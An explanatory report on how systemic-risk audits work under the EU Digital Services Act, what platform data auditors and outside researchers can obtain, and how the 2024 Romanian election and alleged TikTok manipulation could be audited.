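# Systemic-risk audits of very large online platforms: what data they need and whether research APIs supply it

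## What is a systemic-risk audit, and who carries one out?

The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the European Union's main law on online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Some of its rules apply to services of every size, but a stricter set applies only to the largest. Operators of the largest services must look for the harm their services may do to society, reduce it, and open their work to inspection. The legal term for these harms is "systemic risks", and they range from the sale of dangerous goods to the manipulation of elections.

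A systemic-risk audit is an independent check of such risks, or of the measures a platform takes against them. The Act itself uses "audit" more narrowly, for a yearly examination that the platform commissions and pays for. Here, "paid audit" means only that examination. A university group that measures how far false claims about a vote spread on TikTok also carries out a systemic-risk audit, even though TikTok did not hire it.

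### Which services count as very large

The stricter rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as "very large online platforms" (VLOPs) or "very large online search engines". To be designated, a service must have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the Commission withdraws the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

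*The Digital Services Act*, a book chapter by Sekwenz and Gsenger (2025), explains that a person who only watches or reads counts as an active user, with or without an account. Companies supply their own user figures, but the Commission can also rely on other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by withholding its figures.

In April 2023, the European Commission named the first 17 platforms and two search engines, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Google Search (*Digital Services Act*, 2023). The 6 November 2026 version of its *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* has 25 platforms and three search engines. YouTube is the largest, with 416.6 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 135.9 million, X has 115.1 million, and the pornography site XNXX has exactly 45 million.

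The Commission's most recent designations, on 31 August 2026, were ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. It designated ChatGPT as a search engine. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, Bruns (2026) explains, in notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, that the DSA has no separate category for very large AI services and that ChatGPT now includes search functions. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the three have until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, so their first risk assessments are not due until then.

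In the Act's preamble, the European Union's lawmakers explain why they single out very large services. Services with this reach influence public debate and how people find information, their operators generally design them to suit a business that often depends on advertising, and the resulting risks can have a disproportionate effect across the Union. Sekwenz and Gsenger also report a more practical assumption, that companies of this size can afford the work.

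User numbers are only a rough proxy for influence, though. Zalando, an online clothes shop, has the same duties as TikTok. It challenged its designation in court, lost in September 2025 and has appealed, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary of the law and its cases. Conversely, a network that half the voters of a small member state read every day may have far fewer users than the 45 million threshold, and then nobody can use the DSA to make it assess its systemic risks.

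### The yearly cycle

The cycle starts with the platform's own risk assessment. Article 34 requires the platform to identify and assess the systemic risks that stem from how its service is designed, how it works and how people use it. It must do so at least once a year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must weigh the severity and probability of each risk and account for regional and linguistic differences, so an assessment that looked only at English-language posts would be inadequate for an election in Romania.

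Article 34 also requires the platform to examine its recommender system, content moderation, terms of use and their enforcement, advertising, and data practices. A recommender system is the software that chooses what to show each user and in what order, such as the videos in a TikTok feed or the products on a marketplace. Auditors care about it because the ranking can affect whether a post reaches forty people or four million, and they cannot tell which from the post alone. Very large platforms must offer users at least one version that does not rely on profiling them. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*, an overview for the public, gives a chronological feed as an example.

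Under Article 35, the platform must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The Act lists many options, such as changing the interface, handling complaints about illegal posts faster, retesting the recommender system or marking deepfakes clearly. The platform must pay particular attention to how each measure affects fundamental rights, including free expression. Checking whether a measure works is harder than spotting a risk, because the examiner has to work out what would have happened without it. This usually takes data from before and after the change, or from users whom the change did not reach.

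Then comes the paid audit. Article 37 obliges the platform to hire an outside organisation, at its own expense and at least once a year, to judge whether it has met its obligations. Several rules protect the auditor's independence:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the same matters in the preceding 12 months, and must stay out of that business for 12 months afterwards.
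- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor could not examine something, it must explain why. Any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations, and the platform has one month to set out how it will follow them or justify not doing so.

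Finally, the platform must publish its risk assessment, its measures, the audit report and its response to the auditor within three months of receiving the audit report, under Article 42. Because the deadline depends on the audit, a risk assessment can be many months old before the public sees it. The platform may cut confidential passages from the public version, but regulators receive the full text.

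Sekwenz and Gsenger borrow the term "enforced self-regulation" for this arrangement. The company first assesses its own risks, others review that assessment, and the regulator steps in last.

### The four groups of risk

Article 34 sorts systemic risks into four groups. The examples below come from enforcement cases, except the second, which comes from the Act's preamble.

- **Illegal content.** In May 2026 the Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products on its site, as PPC Land reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).
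- **Harm to fundamental rights**, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination. People may, for instance, flood a platform with abusive complaints about someone's posts in order to silence that person.
- **Harm to civic discourse, elections or public security.** In December 2024 the Commission sent TikTok a retention order, an instruction to preserve records, in connection with the Romanian elections.
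- **Harm to health, minors or well-being**, a group that also takes in gender-based violence. In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design on Instagram and Facebook. Preliminary findings are provisional, and a final decision may differ.

Only the first group is about illegal material as such. Under the preamble, platforms should also look at legal information that adds to a systemic risk, most obviously disinformation. An examiner therefore can't just count unlawful posts. A single misleading video about a polling station may be trivial, but it becomes a risk to an election if the recommender system shows it to a million voters the night before. The examiner needs to know who saw what, how often and why, and much of that information is on the platform's own servers.

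### Four examiners and their data

Four kinds of examiner look into these risks, and their rights to data differ widely.

| Examiner | Data it can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Everything it holds; it need ask nobody | It judges its own product |
| The paid auditor | All relevant data and premises, plus answers to its questions (Article 37) | The platform chooses and pays it |
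| The regulator | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of algorithms (Article 40); the Commission can also inspect premises and order access to databases (Articles 69 and 72) | It may use data obtained under Article 40 only to check compliance |
| The outside researcher | Publicly accessible data (Article 40(12)); specified non-public data, if a regulator approves the request (Article 40(4)) | It sees nothing else unless it collects the data itself |

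"The regulator" here means either the Commission or a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA in each member state. The Commission supervises the very large services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers notes. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its EU base handles researchers' requests for that platform's internal data. Because many technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, the Irish coordinator is responsible for 17 of the 28 services on the European Commission's list.

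Outside researchers have two legal routes to platform data. Under Article 40(12), researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can obtain data that is "publicly accessible" on the platform without a regulator's approval, though the scope of that phrase is still disputed. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as records of who saw a post, and requires the coordinator to vet both the researcher and the request. It also expressly includes research into whether a platform's countermeasures work, while Article 40(12) mentions only detecting and understanding the risks.

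One reason to concentrate on outside researchers is that vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make their results available free of charge. Platforms have an obvious interest in judging themselves leniently, and paid auditors, however scrupulous, depend on fees from the companies they audit. The Commission has strong powers and no such conflict, but it must take account of trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may never see much of what it obtains.

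The Act's preamble also allows paid auditors to draw on studies by vetted researchers. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national coordinators together, must publish a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks, and the report's sources include evidence from Article 40 research. *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA*, a scholarly article, describes the two access rights as widely regarded as pivotal and links them to the legislator's hope for evidence about threats to society and democracy.

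Independence removes one motive for overlooking problems, but it doesn't supply missing data. An outside researcher who can retrieve only a fifth of the relevant posts may be sincerely and confidently wrong. The researcher also starts with less knowledge than any other examiner. Bruns reports from Weller's keynote that anyone who wants non-public data must first imagine what the platform might hold, because outsiders can't look. The value of an independent audit therefore depends heavily on the data the auditor receives.

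### The researcher's tools

Most of that data arrives through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one computer program request data from another. An approved researcher might write a short script that asks for every public video posted in Romania in a given week whose description contains a candidate's name. The platform's server then returns the matching records in a form ready for statistical analysis. Examples include the TikTok Research API and the Meta Content Library API. The platform builds the interface, so it decides which posts a query can find and which details come with them. A researcher who receives 8,000 records cannot tell from those records alone whether 8,000 or 20,000 videos matched.

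The details that accompany a post are its metadata: when it was posted, how many views it has, any warning label, and signs that moderators have acted on it. In a systemic-risk audit, metadata often matters more than the content. Two copies of the same false claim, one with 300 views and the other with 3 million, pose very different risks. The preamble to the European Union's Digital Services Act lists reactions, shares, comments and impressions (the number of times a platform displayed a post) among the data that researchers should be able to obtain.

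An API query does not show what any particular person's feed looked like. Researchers can study this with sockpuppet accounts, which they run themselves, often with a program. These accounts record what a platform shows to a user who behaves in a set way. A team might open two accounts on the same day, have one linger on videos from the governing party and the other on videos from the opposition, and compare the two feeds a week later. The team can then observe the recommender system without relying on the platform to report what it displayed. But a scripted account imitates a voter only crudely, and a few dozen of them cannot show how many real people saw the same thing.

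## What do the platforms' own reports and paid audits show?

Outside researchers can read quite a lot before they request any data. The first round of published risk assessments and paid audits ran to thousands of pages, which, as Lawfare notes, hardly anyone outside expert circles read. Services don't have to publish until their second year under the rules, according to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, so the first platforms did not have to publish their 2023 assessments. When a journalist asked for X's, the Commission refused even to consider releasing it. The European Ombudswoman criticised that refusal, as Digital Watch reports in *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. The public record therefore starts in late 2024, when 19 services published risk assessments within two weeks of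 each other, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*.

### How a paid audit works

The platform hires and pays its auditor under rules set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024). Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls (the processes and tests it uses to monitor its own compliance), the benchmarks it measures itself against, and explanations of the relevant algorithms. During the audit, it must give the auditor access to its data, including personal data, and to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. It may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

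The auditor must reach its conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance, based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. To decide how much evidence is enough, the auditor first estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. That risk depends on how prone the type of service is to breaking the rule, how likely the platform's controls are to miss a violation, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too. A video app with many teenage users and patchy records needs more testing than a hotel-booking site with good records.

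The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty and combines these into an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, which makes the overall result nearly useless. In the 2025 round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is itself one of the firms that audit platforms. Auditors also apply the rule inconsistently. X received a negative overall opinion without any negative conclusions because the Commission had so many investigations open against it. Facebook and Instagram were in the same situation but received no overall opinion.

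A bigger weakness is that the auditor derives its criteria from benchmarks the platform supplies. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark is poor, the regulation's preamble prescribes a conclusion of "positive with comments", not "negative". For example, if a platform aims to review reported election posts within 72 hours and does so, the auditor may remark that 72 hours is far too long in the last days before a vote, but the conclusion is still positive.

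The regulation also requires the auditor to answer more demanding questions, including whether the platform identified its risks appropriately, and whether and how it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also compare how the platform dealt with each risk before and after introducing countermeasures. An auditor who did this work thoroughly would need much the same data as an outside researcher. But the auditor has to test the algorithms themselves only if it has reasonable doubts or decides that such tests are necessary, so the amount of testing depends largely on how sceptical the auditor chooses to be.

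### The first round, late 2024

In *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the first reports as a step towards transparency but found them seriously inadequate. Its main criticism was that platforms attributed risk to users' harmful posts and said little about their own design. Snap, for example, wrote seven pages about physical and mental well-being but mostly left out the features that might affect it, such as Quick Add, which can recommend adults to minors.

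TikTok's risk assessment highlighted a tool that lets minors and parents set daily limits on screen time, but neither the assessment nor the paid audit considered whether the tool works. This omission is more troubling because, according to the institute, documents released in US litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected time-management tools to do little about harmful or problematic use by minors.

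The institute also found few data, metrics or methods in either the assessments or the audits, and no common definitions. Each platform and each auditor had largely used its own approach, which makes it hard to compare TikTok with YouTube. The institute's proposed remedies included user surveys and the aggregated results of product experiments. Platforms routinely test changes on some users and compare those users with the rest, so they may already have the evidence needed to judge a safety measure.

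Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 audit reports and found that on systemic risks the auditors mostly checked whether the platform had documented a process and listed a countermeasure for each risk. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits. The auditors' recommendations were also cautious. At least three auditors advised their clients to write a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular launch should have triggered one.

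FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic-risk duties. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender system, moderation and advertising. X also said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. Under X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, more borderline posts stay up but reach fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI objected that it should also have considered the risk of leaving those posts up.

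X declined to follow the recommendations and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the next round. BDO belongs to an industry coalition that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. The coalition says this is because the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors are more concerned about liability, since a clear conclusion could later conflict with the Commission's decision. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The switch led to a milder report, though nobody has shown that X intended this, and the DSA does not forbid changing auditors.

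### What auditors concluded about researchers' access

KPMG's comparison of the 2025 audit round shows how much the results vary by type of duty. The percentages are rounded shares of the services to which each duty applied.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly notify people of decisions on content they reported (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
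| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Give researchers publicly accessible data (Article 40(12)) | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

Auditors appear willing to fail a client on concrete duties, such as sending a notification on time. On systemic risks they fall back on "positive with comments", as one would expect when the platform supplies the criteria.

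The last row is harder to explain that way, because giving researchers data is a fairly concrete duty, yet no auditor reached a negative conclusion on it. Part of the reason is again that auditors stayed silent on several social media platforms under investigation. The Commission, however, found X in breach of Article 40(12), according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. It has also issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta on researcher access, as the law firm Slaughter and May reports in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Auditors may also have checked only that a platform has an application form and answers applicants, which is easy to verify. KPMG's summary mentions no auditor who tried to find out whether the research API returns all the posts it should.

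Auditors had little to examine on access to non-public data, because the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, after the audit period. About half the services treated the relevant paragraphs as not applicable. Auditors reached conclusions on the others' policies and intake procedures, although KPMG notes that no requests had come in. The 2026 audits should be more informative, because they cover the new access rules and, for platforms that signed it, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains.

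### The 2026 round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) surveyed the 2026 reports on 1 December, while platforms were still publishing them. The reports had improved in one respect, because most companies now compared their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. This gives readers at least one standard that the platforms did not write themselves.

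TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it's unclear whether that was all the synthetic content on the platform. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of such videos if users posted 80 million, but only about 10% if they posted 750 million. A higher figure next year could mean better detection or simply more AI videos. The count also doesn't show how many people watched the unlabelled ones.

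In its report, X acknowledged that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to create, but it mostly discussed images made elsewhere rather than with its own chatbot, Grok. The Commission is investigating X over the risk that Grok produced sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

The Pornhub audit is the best evidence that a paid auditor can disagree with its client on substance. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The Commission has reached a similar preliminary view of Pornhub and three other pornography sites, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*. However, auditors can only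 recommend changes, and Pornhub kept its policy after FTI's first negative conclusion.

### Scam advertisements at Meta

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that yearly self-assessment had failed in Meta's case. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk then remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports.

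An unchanged risk doesn't prove neglect, because scammers adapt and may offset a company's efforts. But the Commission alleges specific failures. It says Meta did not sufficiently assess known tactics, such as AI-generated or manipulated footage of public figures appearing to recommend an investment. It also says Meta failed to put in place or adapt measures against fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. Meta can still contest these allegations before any final decision.

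The paid audits gave the public little warning. The Commission had opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024. Albert reports that in the first round of audits, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no opinion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The published documents therefore showed that Meta acknowledged the problem, but not whether the auditor considered its response adequate. The Commission built its case from Meta's replies to its questions and other internal material, publicly available outside evidence, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators.

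### What paid audits can do, and what they leave to others

Paid audits are still useful. An auditor can ask an engineer why the recommender system favours certain videos, run the system in a test environment, and check the logs to see whether a safeguard operated all year or only during the inspection. Outside researchers have no comparable access. Auditors must also check every duty each year, including routine ones, and the 43% failure rate on notifications suggests that this is worth doing. Legal liability should also help, because a firm may be held responsible for certifying compliance too generously, but if Albert is right, its main effect so far has been to encourage auditors to say nothing when the stakes are highest.

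The audits are also slow to reach the public. EY's second audit of Google's services covered June 2024 to May 2025, and EY finished it in August 2025, according to Google. The reports from that round appeared in late November and early December. The last European Parliament election was in June 2024, so anything EY found about it would have become public about 17 months later.

In principle, an auditor could do much of what outside researchers do. The regulation's preamble mentions scraping (collecting data from a platform's pages by program) and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail). The difference is who chooses the question and the standard. A researcher can decide that 72 hours is too slow, apply the same measure to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and publish the method so others can repeat it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore treats researchers' access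 to data as a complement to audits and Commission investigations, and urges the Commission to make both legal routes work.

TikTok's AI labels would be a good place to begin. A research team could draw a random sample of the videos that people in one country watched during a month, have trained reviewers judge which were AI-generated, and count how many of those carried a label. Reviewers would make mistakes and miss convincing fakes, but the team would have an estimate of the missing total that did not depend on TikTok's own detection. The sample would need to include videos TikTok has since removed, with the view count and label history of each video.

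## What data does an audit of election manipulation need?

An election audit usually starts from an accusation, such as "TikTok endangered the Romanian presidential election". An auditor has to break this into several claims and test them separately, because they need different evidence: that someone posted misleading or unlawful material; that many voters saw it, partly because TikTok's recommender system promoted it; that the accounts promoting it worked together; that somebody paid for it; that TikTok did too little to stop it; and that some people voted differently as a result. An auditor can easily find good evidence about the posts but no evidence that they changed anyone's vote.

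*The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) identifies the data researchers would need to study the 2024 Romanian election. It reviews the data used in earlier studies of election manipulation and groups them into eight categories: content, users, engagement, moderation, timing, networks, algorithms and location. The table below covers much the same data but starts from the questions an auditor would ask, and it adds what the auditor should compare the data with.

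| Question | Data fields | Time resolution | Comparison group or denominator | Public or internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did people post? | Text, video, sound, hashtags and account name, including posts since deleted or removed | Minute of posting; collection before posts disappear | All public posts about the election in that country | Public while the post is up, internal afterwards |
| Who saw it? | Views, number of different viewers, their region and age band, and whether they came from the feed, search or a followed account | Daily, and hourly just before the vote | All views of election posts in that country | Total views often public; the rest internal |
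| Did the recommender amplify it? | Impressions by source, ranking scores and signals, log of changes to the system | Each impression; date of each change | Similar posts for other candidates, or similar users with a different feed | Internal; sockpuppet accounts can sample the results |
| Did accounts act together? | Account creation dates, posts, comments, shares, follower links, shared devices or connections | Seconds | Ordinary supporters of any candidate | Activity partly public; device and connection data internal |
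| Who paid? | Sponsor, amount, advertising label, influencer deals, livestream gifts | Date of payment and of posting | All political posts by influencers, labelled or not | Declared advertisements public; other payments internal or off the platform |
| What did the platform do? | User reports, removals, labels, demotions, suspensions and the reasons for them | Time of report and of action, with views at both | All posts that broke the same rule, including those left up | Labels public; most of the rest internal |
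| Did it change anyone's behaviour? | Each person's exposure log, linked to survey answers or voting records | Before and after exposure | Similar people who did not see the material, ideally chosen at random | Internal, plus data from outside the platform |

"Public" here means that any visitor to the platform can see the item, which doesn't guarantee that a research API supplies it.

To estimate how many voters a video could have influenced, an audit needs view counts recorded before the vote or a history of the count from the platform. Suppose a researcher looks up a campaign video a week after the vote and finds 3 million views. If the candidate was a surprise winner, many of those viewers may have looked for the video after the polls closed, and perhaps only 200,000 people saw it in time to be influenced. The researcher can't tell from that single count how many of the views came before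 the vote.

Detecting coordination requires even more precise timestamps. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026), a study of posts on X, Facebook and Reddit, looks for accounts that retweet in rapid succession or post similar messages at nearly the same time. With only the date of each post, an auditor can't distinguish a network that reacts within ten seconds from a few hundred people who happened to share a popular joke that day.

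### The Romanian election of 2024

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who stood as an independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. Opinion polls had given little indication that he would win. According to *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*, a decision of the European Court of Human Rights, Romania's defence council announced four days later that cyber-attacks had targeted the election. The council also said that TikTok had given one candidate, whom everyone recognised as Georgescu, massive exposure and preferential treatment, and that his videos lacked the labels required by electoral rules.

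The Constitutional Court nevertheless confirmed the result on 2 December, after a recount. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes behind the council's statement. The notes alleged manipulation of TikTok, suspicious financial transactions and interference by a foreign state (Verfassungsblog, 2024). *Top court annuls Romania's first round of presidential voting* (Associated Press, via PBS, 2024) describes an alleged Russian campaign involving thousands of accounts on platforms such as TikTok and Telegram. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the entire election.

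*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons. One candidate's campaign had misused social media algorithms, his material lacked the required marks of electoral advertising, and he had received preferential treatment on the platforms. He had also declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the intelligence notes. Dobrescu mentions no data from TikTok itself. Goanta and colleagues point out that the intelligence agencies did not make clear how they had investigated the platform, and that journalists could only scrape it or use third-party tools.

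The evidence therefore establishes less than the agencies alleged. The vote count and the declaration of a zero budget are on record, and the court found that campaign material lacked the required marks. TikTok reported that it removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). The published evidence doesn't show how many of Georgescu's views came from covert activity, or whether he would have reached the run-off without it.

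Romanians still disagree about the annulment of the 2024 presidential election. On 23 November 2026, the nationalist party AUR presented a report of more than 400 pages with accusations against the court, the secret services and the European Commission (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). Prosecutors had already confirmed opening a criminal file in July 2026 after 600 complaints about the annulment (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*).

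Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun and is now president, responded to the AUR report on 27 November. According to Nitu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*, he said that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for the annulment. Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*, reports that the ground was undeclared campaign spending. If so, the case needs much less platform data. Investigators can compare a candidate's declaration with bank transfers and invoices without measuring views, although they may need the platform's help to find out which videos the money bought.

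### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission is instead examining whether TikTok managed the risk properly. The Commission says it asked TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube about their recommender systems and elections on 2 October 2024. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December. The Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) names two areas, which correspond closely to the two factors that Goanta and colleagues chose for their study. The first is the recommender system, particularly the risk that coordinated or automated accounts exploit it. The second is TikTok's policy on political advertisements and paid political content. In both areas the Commission is also asking whether TikTok took account of regional and linguistic differences.

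Before opening the case, the Commission had ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to national elections held in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. The order matters for every row of the table because platforms don't keep all their records forever. It preserves the data for the Commission's use but doesn't give outside researchers access to it.

Nearly two years later the case was still open, and the DSA sets no deadline for closing it. On 8 October 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Romanian journalists that the Commission was asking TikTok for a lot of evidence. He added that any other election in Europe, which would include Hungary's in 2026, could now contribute to the investigation. In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish the results of its investigations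 into platforms, as reported in Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026).

### Platform manipulation

Goanta and colleagues define platform manipulation as the deliberate use of a platform's features to influence opinion or behaviour, often by deceptive means. The alleged manipulation in Romania began with a network of accounts posting favourable comments under videos about Georgescu. TikTok counted the comments as engagement, so it showed the videos to more people and began to suggest related searches. Real users then watched, commented and shared, and after a while the campaign may no longer have needed the fake accounts.

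To test this explanation, a researcher would start with the comments and the age of the accounts that posted them. Four hundred enthusiastic comments within three minutes, from accounts opened the same week, would be suspicious. But real supporters also comment quickly, and many people open a TikTok account during a campaign, so the researcher has to run the same test on the other candidates' videos. If the test flags 5% of the commenters under Georgescu's videos and 4% under everyone else's, the difference is little evidence of manipulation.

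Coordination can also involve real people. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) describes an investigation by DFR Lab, a research group, into how Telegram served as a command hub for Georgescu's campaign. Organisers sent material to thousands of volunteers and told them to personalise it before posting. This helped the posts get past filters for repetitive content, and would presumably also hide them from researchers searching for near-identical posts. Albert notes that such coordination isn't necessarily illegal, since campaigns have always told their supporters what to say. Even complete data from TikTok would not reveal the instructions, because they were on Telegram, which was not subject to the DSA's strictest duties at the time.

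Several studies of the 2016 US election avoided much of this difficulty because they began with a list of accounts known to belong to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. Researchers could then study what those accounts posted and who engaged with them. In Romania, the nearest equivalent would be the accounts in the six networks that TikTok removed. An auditor would need the account names, their posts and the dates of removal, since a network that TikTok shut down in March could not have posted in the weeks before the vote, while one it shut down afterwards could have.

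Even a complete list would not show what those accounts achieved. To measure that, an auditor needs the ranking signals, which are the inputs the recommender system uses to decide whom to show a video. Suppose the six networks supplied only 2% of all comments on Georgescu's videos, but most of these arrived in the first half-hour, when a video has little other engagement. They may still have determined whether TikTok showed the videos widely. Someone with access to the system could estimate this by removing the fake comments from the records and ranking the videos again, but outsiders can't do that with public data.

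### Hidden advertising

The other factor in the study is unlabelled political advertising. Goanta and colleagues collected evidence that at least one undisclosed campaign used micro-influencers, people with a modest but loyal following, to promote an unnamed ideal candidate. Promoters also amplified political content using TikTok's livestream gifts, which viewers buy and send to the person on screen. TikTok prohibits political advertising, as Albert notes, so researchers can't expect to find these deals among its declared advertisements.

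Researchers usually look for hidden advertising by collecting posts with tags such as "#ad", training a program to recognise what these posts have in common, and running it on posts without the tag. Most of this work concerns commercial products. A video in which a young woman says the next president should be honest and love the country contains no brand name or discount code and may not mention a politician. If she was paid, most of the evidence may be outside the video.

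The best clue to a paid campaign may be that thirty influencers described the ideal president in similar words in the same week, but a researcher would also want to see the payments. If the deal went through the platform's creator marketplace, the platform may have a record. If an agency paid by bank transfer, only the agency, the influencers and perhaps the tax authorities know. Romanian tax investigators looked into influencers' role in the election, according to press coverage that Goanta and colleagues cite.

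An audit also needs data on who paid for a campaign, because the payer may not be on the side that benefited. Goanta and colleagues cite the Romanian outlet Snoop, which traced one TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party. The party had its own candidate, but the campaign ended up supporting Georgescu. An auditor who saw only that the videos helped Georgescu might reasonably have concluded that his side had paid for them. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, examined the annulment of elections after the Romanian case. G4Media reports that the commission wants platforms to be required to disclose data on political advertising and its sponsors.

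TikTok's rules may also affect how much advertising stays hidden. Many influencers believe that platforms restrict the reach of posts labelled as advertising, which gives them a reason to omit the label. Goanta and colleagues suggest comparing engagement over time for labelled advertisements, unlabelled advertisements and ordinary posts. Researchers would also need ranking data to find out whether the recommender system treats labelled posts worse. Viewers may swipe past a post when they see that it is paid for, and the public counters would look the same either way.

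### Prevalence, amplification and effect

The rows of the table support three levels of claim, each needing more data than the one before. A prevalence claim is about how much manipulated material there was and how many people saw it. An amplification claim is that the platform's system gave the material more exposure than it would otherwise have had. A causal claim is that the exposure changed what people believed or did.

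The **prevalence** of election manipulation depends on what an audit counts. If a covert network posted 200 of 10,000 videos about an election, it produced 2% of the videos. If those 200 videos received 6 million of the 20 million total views, the network accounted for 30% of views. Those 6 million views could come from 3 million people who each watched two videos, or from 100,000 people who each watched sixty. Calculating the network's share of videos requires a complete list of posts, and calculating its share of views requires view counts for all of them. Only the platform can supply the number of different viewers.

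In several of the studies that Goanta and colleagues review, researchers identified the audience themselves. For the 2016 US election, Allcott and Gentzkow combined browsing data, surveys and fact-checkers' verdicts, while Grinberg and colleagues matched public voter registration records to Twitter accounts and studied which false stories these people were exposed to. Both approaches start from people instead of posts, so they can show how unevenly exposure is spread. But a follower network shows only what could have reached a person, and it would show much less on TikTok, where the feed consists largely of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

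Measuring **amplification** requires comparing the actual feed with a second feed. A simple measure is a candidate's share of election-video impressions in the actual feed divided by their share in the comparison feed. If Georgescu's videos received 12% of these impressions on TikTok and would have received 4% in the comparison feed, the amplification is threefold.

The measured amplification then depends on the baseline. A newcomer with few followers hardly appears in a chronological feed of followed accounts, so against that baseline almost any success on the "For You" page, TikTok's main feed of recommended videos, would count as amplification. A researcher could instead match each of Georgescu's videos with a rival's video that had attracted the same engagement in its first hour. That would detect a system that favoured Georgescu for reasons other than early engagement, but it would miss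 the effect of fake comments, because the matching would already account for the early engagement they created.

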